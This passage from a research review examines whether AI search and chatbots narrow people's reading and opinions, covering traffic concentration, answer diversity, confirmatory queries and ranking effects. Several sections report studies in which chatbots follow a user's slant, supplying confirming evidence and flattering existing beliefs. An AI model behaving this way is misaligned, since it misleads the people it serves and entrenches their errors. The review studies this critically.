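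ChatGPT spreads its referrals far more broadly than Google does across the whole web, but far more narrowly among news sites. Shi and colleagues report that large sites such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok receive a larger share of the visits Google sends than of those ChatGPT sends. A list of news and media publishers excludes most of these sites, which removes much of Google's apparent concentration.

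The studies also differ in their data and dates, and Zhou and colleagues included visits from outside Google in their figures for ordinary search. Repeating Shi and colleagues' calculation with only the 8,082 news and media sites would show how much of the disagreement remains. Until someone does, neither study should be cited as proof that AI search concentrates traffic or spreads it out. The news figures are more relevant to political views, because a person can visit several sites, such as a dictionary, a tax calculator and a programming manual, without encountering an opinion.

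Visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated than visits from Google across the whole web, but more concentrated within individual households. In weeks when a household made at least ten visits from each service, its normalized HHI averaged 0.130 for ChatGPT and 0.077 for Google. These heavy users are few, but the measure works best for them because a household with two clicks can hardly show a pattern.

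### What happens to smaller sites

A chatbot can change which websites people visit even without giving links. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied browsing in 2022 and 2023, when almost all chatbots answered from their training alone. They followed 2,041 people who took up a chatbot and compared those who had started with those who had not yet. From about 20 weeks after starting, people made over 20% fewer searches on ordinary search engines.

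Their visits to smaller websites fell, as did search engine referrals to those sites, but their visits to the busiest websites did not. Educational sites and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost visitors, while Wikipedia and Reddit showed no significant loss. A plausible reason is that people know the big sites and can go straight to them, but find small sites mainly when searching for something else.

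Shi and colleagues found a similar fall in households' ordinary searches, which were down about 39% from their earlier level 20 to 30 weeks after the households began to use ChatGPT regularly. In the first four weeks, however, searches rose. Shi and colleagues report that Gholami and colleagues also found a brief rise and suggested that chatbots and search engines can complement each other. A new job or a sick parent may well lead someone to use both more at first.

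The same possibility makes the later fall hard to interpret, because people choose when to start using a chatbot. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change whose timing households did not choose: on February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with households that used Gemini, and found no detectable change in ordinary searches overall. Among households that had searched little beforehand, searches fell by about 36%. Web search in a chatbot therefore probably replaces some ordinary searching, but the much larger declines after adoption may be due in large part to other changes in people's lives.

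Gholami and colleagues also found, according to Shi and colleagues, that the visits chatbots send to other websites are no more concentrated than visits from ordinary search. Small sites could still have lost many visits, because the losses come from searches that no longer happen. In Shi and colleagues' records, ChatGPT sent other websites about 0.5% as many visits as Google did. Even if all of those visits had gone to small sites, a 1% fall in visits from Google to small sites could have cancelled much of the gain. ChatGPT has grown since July 2025, so the ratio will have changed, but the owner of a small site still needs to know how many visits come from each to tell whether AI search has helped the site.

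### What scientists read and cite

Scientists list their sources, so they offer a useful further test. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first examines what scientists read, using records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers. The records include the search engine that each reader came from. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. If AI search pushed people towards famous papers, readers from Bing should then have shifted towards those papers, compared with readers from Google.

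Readers who came from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than the comparison with Google would predict. The papers they opened were newer by 0.18 years at the median, and other scientists had cited them less often.

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied whether scientists cite different works after they start writing with a language model. They used the wording of abstracts to identify scientists who had probably started using one, and compared their references before and after with those of similar scientists who showed no sign of use. The users became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had a citation score 2.3% lower.

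Apart from the figures for books, these changes are small, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused them. The reading data show who came from Bing but not who used its chatbot, and the publicity may have attracted a different sort of user. The wording of an abstract is a sign that someone had help with writing, but not that they had help finding papers. A preference for less-cited work also does not guarantee variety, since many scientists could have found the same obscure paper. Still, if AI tools strongly favoured classic papers, at least one of the two tests should have shown some sign of it, and neither did.

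In *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists who use AI benefit individually, while the range of topics that science as a whole studies shrinks. They studied AI in research generally, including programs that analyze data, and did not test AI search.

Both findings could be right. A program that predicts protein shapes works best where data are plentiful, which gives thousands of biologists the same reason to choose the same problems. Each might cite newer and less famous papers than before, even as their field worked on fewer questions. Anyone who looked only at their reference lists would conclude that the field was broadening.

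## How many different claims the answers contain

An AI answer that cites eight websites may still give only one account of its subject, because the model includes only some of the content from each. Measuring the variety of claims therefore requires examining the answer's text. The largest study to do this, by Wright and colleagues, counted the distinct claims in answers from 27 AI systems. The answers became more varied over about three years, but every system still gave a narrower range of claims than the pages returned by an ordinary Google search.

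### Three years of answers

The systems came from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. The oldest dated from November 2022 and the newest, GPT-5, from August 2025. Some of the 155 topics were general, such as democracy or plastic waste, but most were people and events from 12 countries. Each system answered every request from what it had learned in training, and then again with retrieved web pages to draw on, which produced 1.7 million answers in all. The scores below are effective numbers of distinct claims per topic:

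| Source of the claims | Distinct claims |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieved pages | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Top 40 web pages | 3,110 |

Scores rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, so newer models do not seem to give more varied answers automatically. The biggest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, which gave more than five times as many distinct claims as GPT-4o.

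The variety of claims did not increase with model size either. When answering from memory, small models scored about 1,130, medium ones 910 and large ones 724. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so keep returning to the same material. Alternatively, small models may make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because the count includes false claims. The size comparison leaves out OpenAI's models, whose sizes are secret, but GPT-5 had the highest score and is presumably larger than any of the open models.

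Retrieval raised the average score by about 70%. It helped most with general topics and with those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and retrieval raised scores more where those searches found more varied pages (a correlation of 0.73 across the country groups).

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local ones more for none. This suggests that someone who asks in English about Brazil's history will mostly get the version that English speakers have written. All the questions were in English, so the comparison doesn't show what a Brazilian would get by asking in Portuguese.

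### What one reader would see

The search baseline is an odd comparison for an AI answer because it contains far more text than people are likely to read when they look up a topic like democracy. Its pages averaged 12,836 tokens, so the 40 pages for one topic contain about 385,000 words, which would take roughly 26 hours to read. The median page was only 2,132 tokens, so a few very long pages account for much of that total. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that searchers rarely look beyond the top ten results and often not beyond the top three.

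People don't send a chatbot 200 requests about democracy. A fair test for one reader would start from a single question and count the distinct claims that person reads, whether in an AI answer, on the results page or on the pages they open.

Existing figures allow a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues found an average of 12.9 claims in an AI Overview, about 89% of which were consistent with the pages it cited. Overviews on medical questions averaged 283 words in *Does the Citation Matter?*. The median web page in Wright and colleagues' sample has about 1,600 words, so at the same density it would contain about 73 claims. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people opened 0.38 pages per search when they could see an overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. Combining these gives the number of claims per search:

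| Share of each opened page that people read | With an overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 41 | 45 |
| Half | 27 | 22 |
| A quarter | 20 | 11 |

On these assumptions, people would read more claims with an overview unless they read more than about three-quarters of every page they opened. This estimate is crude because it combines studies of different questions, assumes that people read the whole overview, and ignores both the text snippets on the results page and any repetition between the overview and the pages. It also counts claims, which may all support the same position. But it shows that the result for one reader could easily be the opposite of the pooled result.

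In the closest published test, from September 2025, *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems and found that the AI systems often covered a similar range of concepts. On 100 trending searches, a version of GPT-4o that always searched the web covered 72% of the concepts, ordinary results covered 67% and Gemini covered 66%. A version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search covered 51%, and when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive. The test assumes that people read the whole list of results, so it probably overstates the range of concepts they get from ordinary search.

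### Why the pooled comparison still matters

Pooling is the right method for a different question, which is how much a whole population could learn if its members read different things. A fact that only one reader in a thousand comes across can still reach the others if that reader corrects a Wikipedia article or raises an objection at a public meeting. If everyone reads a version of the same answer, there may be no such reader. So a change that gives each reader a few more claims could still leave the population as a whole knowing less.

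For this purpose, the search baseline has faults in both directions. It makes search look too varied because it treats the fortieth page as though people read it as often as the first. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, the top result alone received more than a third of the clicks. The baseline also makes search look too narrow, because Wright and colleagues ran only one search per topic but sent each model 200 requests. Two hundred people searching in their own words would have found many more pages.

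The pages behind AI answers also change more over time than ordinary search results do. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* repeated its queries after two months and found that 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary results. People who ask the same question in different months may therefore read answers based on different pages, although the answers could still make the same points.

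The biggest omission is that each score describes one model, while a population uses several. Search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. Combining GPT-5's claims with those of other assistants might close this modest gap, depending on how much the assistants differ.

### Famous physicists and Euclid's proof

Kirsten and colleagues gave ten models, ranging from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to small open ones, questions that have many valid answers. When asked for a proof about prime numbers, the models gave Euclid's every time. The researchers also wrote six requests that let the model choose a well-known physicist, such as for a short biography, a poem or just a name, and put each request to each model 100 times. The 6,000 answers named 70 physicists, about 6% of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list. When asked for an article, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times.

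The 6% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the request was for someone well known and most of the 1,077 physicists on the list are not. The repetition is better evidence, but Kirsten and colleagues did not ask people the same question, and people might also say "Einstein" most of the time. It is harder to justify that thousands of answers about well-known composers never mention Hans Zimmer or John Williams.

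Follow-up questions asking for alternatives nearly tripled the number of different valid names in ten answers and reduced the most common name's share of the answers from about 11.5% to between 3% and 4%. The researchers tested this only with names, though a student who asked for a different proof would probably get one.

At least for names, asking one assistant for another suggestion gets variety much more efficiently than putting the same question to ten assistants. Across all six professions, the ten models together gave 227 different valid names when each answered every request ten times. A single model given follow-up questions produced between 113 and 159, from a tenth as many answers.

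### Why switching assistants may add little

The best-known evidence that different companies' models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured the answers' similarity with embeddings. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

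These scores are less alarming than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same question will score higher than that because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* scored hardly any higher. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs of answers from the same model passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains after this correction.

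Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the most famous example, the models' metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Among the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could relabel, about 90% compared time to a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, while dozens of other comparisons appeared occasionally. These results don't support a weaver cluster, but they make the river cluster look even more dominant. They also don't show that people's answers would be more varied, since people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

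*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked for single words so that it could count exact matches instead of using embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. When the request was for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the second most common one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

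Parikh could compare 20 of his categories with an older survey of American students. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them, and the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. In a category with those shares, three models would all give the most common answer about a third of the time, and three students about one time in twenty. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". The tasks differed, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first, but the gap is large. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also found that different families of models resembled one another more than people did, although it had only about three people per question.

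The likely causes of agreement on one-word answers affect longer answers too, though a model that always says "oak" might still give three theories of inflation. Parikh tested open models at several stages of their training. Before developers trained them to answer questions, the models already tended to rank the common answer above others. Training on example answers then made them much more likely to give it. In one model, the share of answers that matched the common one rose from 23% to 54% at this stage. Companies that train models on similar text and then on similar examples can end up with similar answers without copying one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough to check.

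Differences in style can hide this agreement from the user. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure, a score of 0 means that different models' answers to the same question are as far apart as randomly paired answers, and 1 means that they are as close as two answers from the same model. Overall meaning scored 0.905 and the content of individual sentences 0.805, but how answers opened scored 0.115 and how they closed 0.101. Someone who switches assistants will notice a new tone and layout, and may mistake nearly the same answer for a second opinion.

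Switching between assistants can still help. On one theorem in Kirsten and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models tended to use one method of proof and Google's another, so a student who consulted both would have learned two methods. Two assistants may also retrieve different web pages, which none of these similarity tests measures.

### Whether newer models are more alike

The studies of change over time seem to contradict one another. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that different companies' answers had grown more similar. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

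| Study | Releases covered | One model's own answers | Different companies' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | More varied | Not compared |
| Patel and colleagues | 2023 to 2026 | Not compared | More alike |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | More alike on most measures | Closer in theme, further apart in detail |

The results differ partly because Wright and colleagues varied the wording 200 times, while Qiu and colleagues repeated exactly the same request. A newer model could respond more to differences in wording and still repeat itself when the wording stays the same. That would help people who each ask in their own way, but not a class of students who all paste in the same homework question.

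The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When Qiu and colleagues compare whole answers by embedding, they find that models from different companies moved 10% closer, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. When they match the answers sentence by sentence, they find that the models moved 9.6% further apart. The second method deserves more weight because it agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42). Wright and colleagues also tried whole-answer embeddings on their own data, and most of the improvement over time no longer showed.

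Parikh's study covers the most recent models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, while several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional ones. He found no clear overall trend once he separated small models from flagships.

The newest model in the count of claims, GPT-5, was 16 months old by December 2026, and later studies measure similarity or word choice instead. GPT-5 made more than five times as many distinct claims as GPT-4o, and needed only 19% more to match the web pages. A newer model may well have passed them already, so the finding that every system falls short of search should be reported with its date.

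## Whether people ask narrower questions

Leung and Urminsky argue that narrowing starts with the query. Someone who likes nuclear power might type "nuclear energy is good", and someone who fears it might type "nuclear energy is bad". Each gets mostly what they asked for, finds it reasonable, and goes on believing much the same thing. This can happen even if both are curious and the system has no information about either of them.

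A question can also be narrow without taking a side. "How much water does a reactor use?" is narrow, but supporters and opponents of nuclear energy could equally well ask it. The query "Nuclear energy is good" is broad and takes a side. If a supporter types it, it is a confirmatory query, meaning one whose wording favours what the asker already believes. Studies of AI search have measured both scope and leaning, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

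### How beliefs get into search terms

Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy, and wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated which way each term leaned.

People's beliefs weakly predicted the direction of their search terms on every topic. The correlation was 0.19 for nuclear energy and between 0.13 and 0.24 for the other topics. Most terms did not lean in either direction. The share that did was 17% for nuclear energy, and it ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

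In a Tulane study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief. The correlation between belief and search term was 0.34 in this group and still 0.31 without that 8%, so most of the tendency to search in line with a belief does not seem to have been deliberate. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* reported that ninety percent of people unknowingly word their searches to reinforce what they believe. That is far from what the study found, and the number may be a garbled version of the 8% result.

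### What opposed searches do to opinions

To find out whether the wording matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposed terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. Because the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, any difference afterwards came from the search. The researchers repeated four of the six topics with ChatGPT, showing 774 people an early version's (GPT-3.5) reply to one of the same terms.

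The table gives the gap between the two groups' average opinions in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d:

| Topic | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 1.08 | 0.1 (misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin | 0.69 | Not tested |

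The published caffeine figure for ChatGPT must be wrong. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for all four topics, but with about 190 people per topic, a gap of 0.1 would be far from significant. The gap would have to be about 0.5 or more to produce that p-value. A later study, in which people searched for a food of their own choice, has a similar error. The paper reports a gap of 1.97, but the test statistic implies about 0.35.

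Even with these corrections, opposed queries clearly made opinions diverge on both Google and ChatGPT. There is no sign that ChatGPT was consistently worse. Its gap was much smaller than Google's on nuclear energy but larger on crime, though the studies used different participants.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether people had guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. They showed 251 people the same balanced results about caffeine, but told one group that the search had been for benefits, another that it had been for risks, and a third that it had been for both. Opinions did not differ between the groups, so the content of the page was responsible.

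ChatGPT's replies did mention the other side. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes a typical reply as about three paragraphs on what the user asked for, followed by a caveat. He thinks the caveat is not enough. His view fits the results, but nobody compared the same replies with and without the caveat. The caveat may have helped a little, and could be one reason the nuclear gap was smaller on ChatGPT than on Google.

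The large gaps in the table come from giving everyone a slanted query that most people would not have written. A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the effect in ordinary use. Everyone wrote a search term about caffeine, but half then searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead. Among people who used their own terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search was associated with a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term.

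A slanted search can change what someone concludes, but the direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of that 0.64, or 7%. Most of the persistence must therefore have had other causes, such as people already knowing something about caffeine.

### Correcting a slanted search

In a study of 130 people, Leung and Urminsky had some participants run a second search on caffeine. Those participants' final beliefs followed their original ones at least as closely as after a single search.

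Asking people to think about their wording worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks, and asked half of them how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term. The gap between the benefit and risk groups was 1.67 points on a seven-point scale without the question and 0.87 with it. The researchers stress that the question did not eliminate the effect, but nearly halving it with one question is a fair result. However, people searching at home are not asked this question.

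The researchers then left people's queries alone and changed the results. In one study, 770 people used a custom search engine to find out how thinking abilities change with age. The engine showed some people Google's results for their own search term and others a broader set that covered both improvement and decline. The average belief was 3.28 among people who saw results for their own term and 3.88 among those who saw the broader set, where higher numbers are more positive about ageing.

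The chatbot version had 793 participants, who wrote their own questions on the same subject and received an answer of about 250 words from ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed the model to give half of them an answer that was as relevant and accurate as possible (narrow), and the other half a balanced answer with pros and cons and several perspectives (broad). Beliefs averaged 3.40 after the narrow answers and 3.98 after the broad ones. In both studies, people rated the broader version about as useful and relevant as the narrower one.

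These results show that a system can counter a slanted question without annoying the person who asked it, so broader answers are a realistic design choice. But the researchers measured only which way opinions moved, not whether beliefs became more accurate. A model told to give pros and cons will find something good to say about ageing however strong the evidence of decline. The researchers also chose subjects on which people are fairly open to persuasion. Leung and Urminsky expect opinions to move less where people hold strong political views, and some people hold such views about nuclear energy.

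### Whether chatbots draw out one-sided questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, directly tested whether people word their questions differently for a chatbot. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial policy, such as universal health care or the cancellation of student debt, and write a short essay. Participants used a conventional search engine, a chatbot, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents: 18 in favour, 20 against and nine neutral.

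They scored each person's questions by subtracting the share that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. If a supporter of nuclear energy asked two questions about its benefits, one about its dangers and one neutral question, the score would be 2/4 − 1/4, or 25%. The averages were:

| System | Net confirmatory queries |
|---|---|
| Conventional search | 1.46% |
| Chatbot | 15.00% |
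| Chatbot with source links | 16.15% |

Both chatbots differed significantly from conventional search, and the links made no difference. But people asked only three or four questions each, so a score of 15% is about half a question per person.

The type of system did not significantly affect how far people's attitudes moved, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But the system did affect how people judged two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, people who had used conventional search agreed with the article on their own side 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The difference was 1.79 points for people who had used the chatbot without links and 1.89 for those who had used it with links. Each group had fewer than 41 people, so some of these differences could come from who happened to be in which group.

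Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express themselves more freely in conversation than in a keyword search. One participant, asking about student debt, called American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy". A keyword search leaves less room for opinion, since people with any view might type "nuclear energy". If Sharma and colleagues are right, the longer queries that Google reports in AI Mode would be a reason for concern, although a longer question can also mention both sides.

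A person who types neutral keywords may still read selectively. People in the conventional search group opened an average of 4.48 articles that supported their views and 3.28 that did not. They expressed their preferences through the links they chose, which chatbot users had less opportunity to do. Comparing only the questions therefore understates how selective people were when using conventional search.

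The setting was also artificial. The search engine matched words by their sound and searched a tiny library, so it was a poor stand-in for Google. Participants had to make at least three queries, and most made about that many, so they may have asked some questions only to meet the minimum. The study took each person about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied the chatbot's slant. The paper's introduction gives 213 participants, but the methods section lists 223, of whom 75 were the chatbot users from the first experiment. The others used a chatbot slanted towards or against their existing view. Net confirmatory querying averaged 42.92% with the agreeing chatbot, 15.57% with the neutral one and 12.33% with the opposing one.

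This effect is larger than in the first experiment, and it suggests that answers shape the questions that follow. A supporter of nuclear energy who reads an enthusiastic answer is more likely to ask for further advantages than about waste. Users of the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. However, Sharma and colleagues reused earlier participants for the neutral group instead of randomly assigning new ones, which weakens comparisons with that group.

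### Studies with real assistants

Later studies have used commercial products but measured slightly different things. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked people to learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google, and to keep a diary. The Google group turned off AI Overviews by adding "-ai" to each search. These are the shares of diary entries that mentioned each behaviour:

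| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 32.65% | 3.57% |
| Following up on their own initiative | 36.73% | 27.86% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9.18% | 44.29% |
| Checking against another source | 3.06% | 19.29% |

"Narrow" here means specific in scope, rather than one-sided like the query "nuclear energy is good". One person gave ChatGPT their approximate height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, which is a sensible use of a tool that can tailor its answer. The drop in browsing is closer to the worry about narrowing, because casual browsing is how people come across things they had not thought to ask about.

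Only 14 of 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of 40 in the Google group finished, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. Liao also worked on the 2024 experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Other evidence suggests that people carry their search habits over to chatbots. In *When the source is a bot*, the same 16 participants showed confirmation bias with Google and with Microsoft's Bing Chat. One of them, convinced that disposable bamboo utensils were harmful, searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages".

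The news experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* suggests that AI answers don't narrow people's questions. Readers with AI answers were 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article, and the researchers found no sign that these readers had shifted to less popular topics. But these results are little help in judging whether readers slant their wording, since a reader could ask three questions about the same news story and slant all of them.

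Some evidence suggests that people ask chatbots more specific questions than they ask search engines. The evidence that they also ask chatbots more one-sided questions comes mainly from one small experiment with a system that nobody uses.

### Answers that follow the user's lead

The effect of a slanted question also depends on how the assistant handles it. Early AI-assisted versions of Bing sometimes rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect on people's beliefs disappeared when Bing did this. But Bing did not do it consistently, and Leung and Urminsky still found the effect in Bing searches about caffeine.

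*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that current assistants reword their search queries using the pages they retrieve and the earlier conversation. Rewording could weaken a user's slant, for example by adding a search on the cost of reactors, or preserve it by carrying over something the user wrote earlier.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond to a user who already leans one way. They asked each contested question twice, with the user leaning towards a different side each time, and scored the replies from −4 to 4 according to which side they favoured. A model that scores 3 when answering a supporter of nuclear energy and −3 when answering an opponent is following the user, while one that scores 3 both times favours nuclear energy whichever way the user leans.

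On 50 questions of public policy, the models behaved in three different ways:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user.
- Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own view.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

All six models could argue either side when asked, so their differences reflect how companies train them rather than what they can do. Pradhan and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and the models might weigh both sides more carefully with more reasoning.

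A model that follows its users' views gives supporters and opponents of nuclear energy different answers, so each person hears one side while the population hears both. A model that always gives its own view challenges some users but tells everybody the same thing. A model that withholds a verdict avoids both problems, as long as its answer still sets out the arguments.

Following the user's framing is harder to defend when the question has a correct answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts that began with an opinion, such as a belief that gravity does not cause objects to fall. The models' answers shifted towards the framing of the prompt even on factual subjects. However, half of the prompts explicitly told the model to support or challenge the user's belief, so in those cases the models may only have been following instructions.

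A slant can also carry over to later questions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers were highly sensitive to the party a user claimed to support. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to political views it inferred from stored memories and custom instructions, even when new questions were about something else. Someone who once praised nuclear energy might therefore get a slanted answer to a neutral question about energy bills.

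### Why a one-sided answer feels like evidence

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that nuclear energy does more good than harm. They assume that if this is true, seven out of ten relevant facts will favour nuclear energy, and if it is false, only three will. Their odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and each favourable fact multiplies them by 7/3. After three such facts, the odds are about 19 to 1, and the user is 95% sure.

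That reasoning is sound if the facts are a random sample. But if the user typed "nuclear energy is good" and the assistant chose three favourable facts to match, the user would have received those facts whether or not the belief was true, so they should have stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result. In their model, the chatbot supplies evidence of the sort that would be typical if the user's belief were true, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence:

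E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible belief, d₀ is what users knew at the start and d₁ is what the chatbot adds. Averaged over many users, the probability given to each belief doesn't change, so the group learns nothing. But each user tends to become surer of whatever they started with. This happens even if they have no bias of their own, because they wrongly assume that the chatbot is showing them a fair sample.

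Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and got further examples from GPT-5.1 before guessing again. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12 but can rule that guess out after seeing 2-8-14.

| Examples chosen by | Found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
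|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| GPT-5.1, told to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| A random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. The main problem seems to have been a lack of examples that could prove those guesses wrong, rather than flattery, because 11.8% of people found the rule with a version told to praise them.

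More people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, though this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in success. The bigger limitation is that the puzzle is abstract and has one right answer. On a subject like nuclear energy, people already have other sources and opinions formed over years, which could make them either harder to mislead or harder to correct.

People who search for support for a false belief can end up believing it less. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which people inclined to believe a piece of misinformation searched online after being told to confirm their view. Their false belief fell more than any other group's. Ordinary search results can include evidence against the view a person is trying to confirm, but an assistant that has learned to agree with users may leave that evidence out.

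## Whether rankings and summaries move opinions

Leung and Urminsky found that people who type opposed search terms into Google come away with different opinions. A search engine could also divide people who type the same terms, by ranking one side's pages first for some of them and the other side's first for the rest. If it ranked the same side first for everyone, it could move a whole population in one direction. Since 2013, researchers have run experiments to test whether rankings move opinions, and some now test written summaries too.

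### The search engine manipulation effect

The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is the shift in opinions or voting preferences that a biased ranking of search results produces. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson described it in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The paper covers five experiments with 4,556 people, all built in much the same way:

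1. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for.
2. They spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, a search engine that the researchers had built to resemble Google. It offered 30 real results, six to a page.
3. They rated the candidates and chose between them again.

Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw a list that began with the pages most favourable to one candidate and ended with those most favourable to the opponent. A second group saw the reverse. In the four American experiments, a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

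The American participants were asked to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010, because few of them would know anything about either. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 general election, with undecided voters who each saw a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

Epstein and Robertson counted the people who chose the candidate their ranking favoured, before the search (x) and after it (x′). They called the proportional increase "vote manipulation power":

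VMP = (x′ − x) / x

| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Chose the favoured candidate | VMP | Change in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
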